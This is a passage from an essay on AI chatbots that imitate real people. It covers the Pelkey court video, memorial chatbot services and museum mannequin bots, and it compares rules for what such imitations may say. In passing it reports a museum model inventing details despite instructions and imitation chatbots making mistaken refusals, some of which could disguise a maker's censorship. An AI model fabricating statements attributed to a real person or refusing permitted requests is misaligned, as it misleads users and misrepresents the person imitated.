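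A label may not fix this. When Gabriel Horcasitas appealed his sentence, the state of Arizona defended the AI video of Christopher Pelkey partly by arguing that it was faithful to him. According to Bot Mutiny, the state said that the script reflected what his sister, Stacey Wales, believed he would have said, that the two were close, and that the script was consistent with something he had written. The appeals court replied that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice, and that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

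A criminal court has to be stricter than a family, but the daughter's chatbot has the same fault, because it presents her belief about her father as a statement by him.

Careful scripting didn't prevent this in Pelkey's case. Wales told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that she had left out anything she wasn't absolutely sure he would say. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that she therefore didn't have the avatar forgive Horcasitas. It said only that Pelkey believed in forgiveness, but the judge still spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness".

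The evidence rule needs another clause to handle the workshop case. If a user asks the imitation to make a decision for the person, and the record doesn't show clearly what that person would decide, the model should step out of the role and say that the record is unclear. The father's chatbot could then quote whatever he wrote about the workshop and decline to choose between his children.

An older kind of chatbot would have done this without any rule. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes Dadbot, which James Vlahos made from about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father. It answered with stories, jokes and recordings that Vlahos had arranged in advance. When asked about something outside the interviews, it could reply awkwardly or not at all. Shi and DiFranzo think a less fluent imitation may sometimes be more accountable because people can see the limits of its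 material.

### Errors and abuse

The prediction rule demands the most knowledge of the person, and the policy-only rule demands none.

| Rule | What the model must know | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | General policy | The person imitated, and anyone who believes the words | A firm obtains a famous critic's praise by asking for it |
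| Prediction | What the person would never say, on any subject | Users it wrongly refuses, and the person whose name goes on the refusal | A company presents its own censorship as the person's character |
| Evidence | How the words will reach an audience, who may set limits, and what the record says | The person, on subjects that nobody listed and the record doesn't cover | Someone selects the documents, or poses as the representative |
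| Labelling | Which parts of an answer the record supports | Readers who see the words without the label | A publisher removes the label, or uses it to excuse a damaging invention |

Abuse of the prediction rule would be hard to detect. Suppose the scientist's chatbot refused to criticise a chemical company that had invested in its maker, and the maker said she would never have been so rude. The model estimates what she would say internally, so an outsider couldn't check whether her character or the investment had produced the refusal. The example of 98 mistaken refusals suggested that models get such estimates wrong often enough for one more mistake to attract little attention.

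The evidence rule leaves a record, but someone must have the right to examine it. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, most of them for remembering dead people or pets. In 53, the only check on whether creators had the right to imitate someone was their own word. In 82, the pages gave little or no useful information about how another person could object, and many offered only a general report form. The services may have better unpublished procedures, but a brother without an account would struggle to find them.

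The family may also be fighting over who controls the chatbot. If the father commissioned it himself, it would probably be his property, and somebody could inherit it with the rest of his estate, according to The Hastings Center. A company that built one from material it found online might own it instead. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife*, a guide to estate planning in the United States, warns that a relative could legally build such a copy from emails and recordings unless the estate plan forbids it. Each child could therefore build a separate chatbot of the father, and each chatbot could favour the child who built it.

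Requiring agreement from everybody involved would prevent some of this. Spitale and Germani describe a proposal for "mutual consent", in which the dead person must have agreed to the chatbot and the survivor must agree to use it. If the son neither donated the messages nor uses the chatbot, this proposal gives him no say. Shi and DiFranzo would let affected relatives ask for notice, review and correction without giving each of them a veto. The son could then challenge the answer about the workshop, but he couldn't have the chatbot deleted merely because it upset him.

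The labelling rule also depends on a record of the person's words, because it requires every answer to be marked as either repeating a recording or guessing. Of the 93 services, 34 clearly labelled their output as AI-generated, but that label doesn't make this distinction. Shi and DiFranzo found that 44 services published too little about their sources for an outsider to understand how the output related to those sources.

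### Changing the role instead of refusing

A company can sometimes avoid choosing between refusing and inventing by changing who the chatbot claims to be. Løvlie's study includes an experiment that did this at the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, where visitors mostly walked past a group of mannequins portraying late nineteenth-century strikers. Maria Padilla Engstrøm, one of Løvlie's students, used ChatGPT with speech recognition and a synthetic voice to let visitors talk to one of the mannequins.

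At first Engstrøm told the model to answer only from the museum's historical sources and to make nothing up. When visitors asked the striker about his favourite dish or whether he had any pets, he gave a stock reply that he knew nothing about that and asked for a question within his area of interest. The model sometimes invented things despite the instructions. Engstrøm tried several prompts, and visitors and museum staff liked the chatbot better the less she restricted it.

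She then gave the model *Pelle the Conqueror*, Martin Andersen Nexø's novel about the workers' struggle of that period, and had it answer as Pelle, the main character. The test users preferred this version and particularly valued hearing one person's story instead of general remarks about the period. Pelle can have a favourite dish without misleading anyone about a real striker. If he said he loved sushi, that would be a mistake, but a less serious one than a museum guide telling visitors that Danish strikers ate it.

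Løvlie reports informal observations from user tests, without measurements, and the original mannequin was a generic worker, not a named person. But a similar problem arose with a chatbot of a real person, the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. The National Gallery of Denmark limited the chatbot to selected sources, and it couldn't say what she had loved or hated. The museum printed cards with questions the chatbot could answer, which Løvlie compares to browsing an FAQ page.

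Both museums started with a stricter rule than any of the four, barring whatever the sources didn't contain. The evidence rule bars only what a record contradicts or somebody has ruled out, so it would let Carl-Nielsen's chatbot guess at her favourite dish. The extra clause for the father's workshop should stay just as narrow, applying to decisions and endorsements that people might act on but not to small talk.

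A fictional role would help in some of the five cases. The employee could practise on an invented manager with the same habits and lose almost nothing. A teacher could have pupils question an invented Virginia planter who argues for slavery, much as Løvlie suggests for museums, and then compare his arguments with Jefferson's letters. The model could let the planter argue freely without attributing new statements to Jefferson, but the planter can't replace Jefferson in a lesson about how the author of the Declaration of Independence could also own slaves.

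The weapons maker could get its three sentences from an invented copywriter, but without the name it hoped to use. The comedian's sketch would lose its target if the minister were fictional. An invented father would not help a daughter who wants to know what her own father meant.

The daughter could still tell her brother in her own voice what she thinks their father wanted. Similarly, Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her brother's script herself at the new sentencing hearing, without the video, so the judge would hear the same words but know that they were hers.
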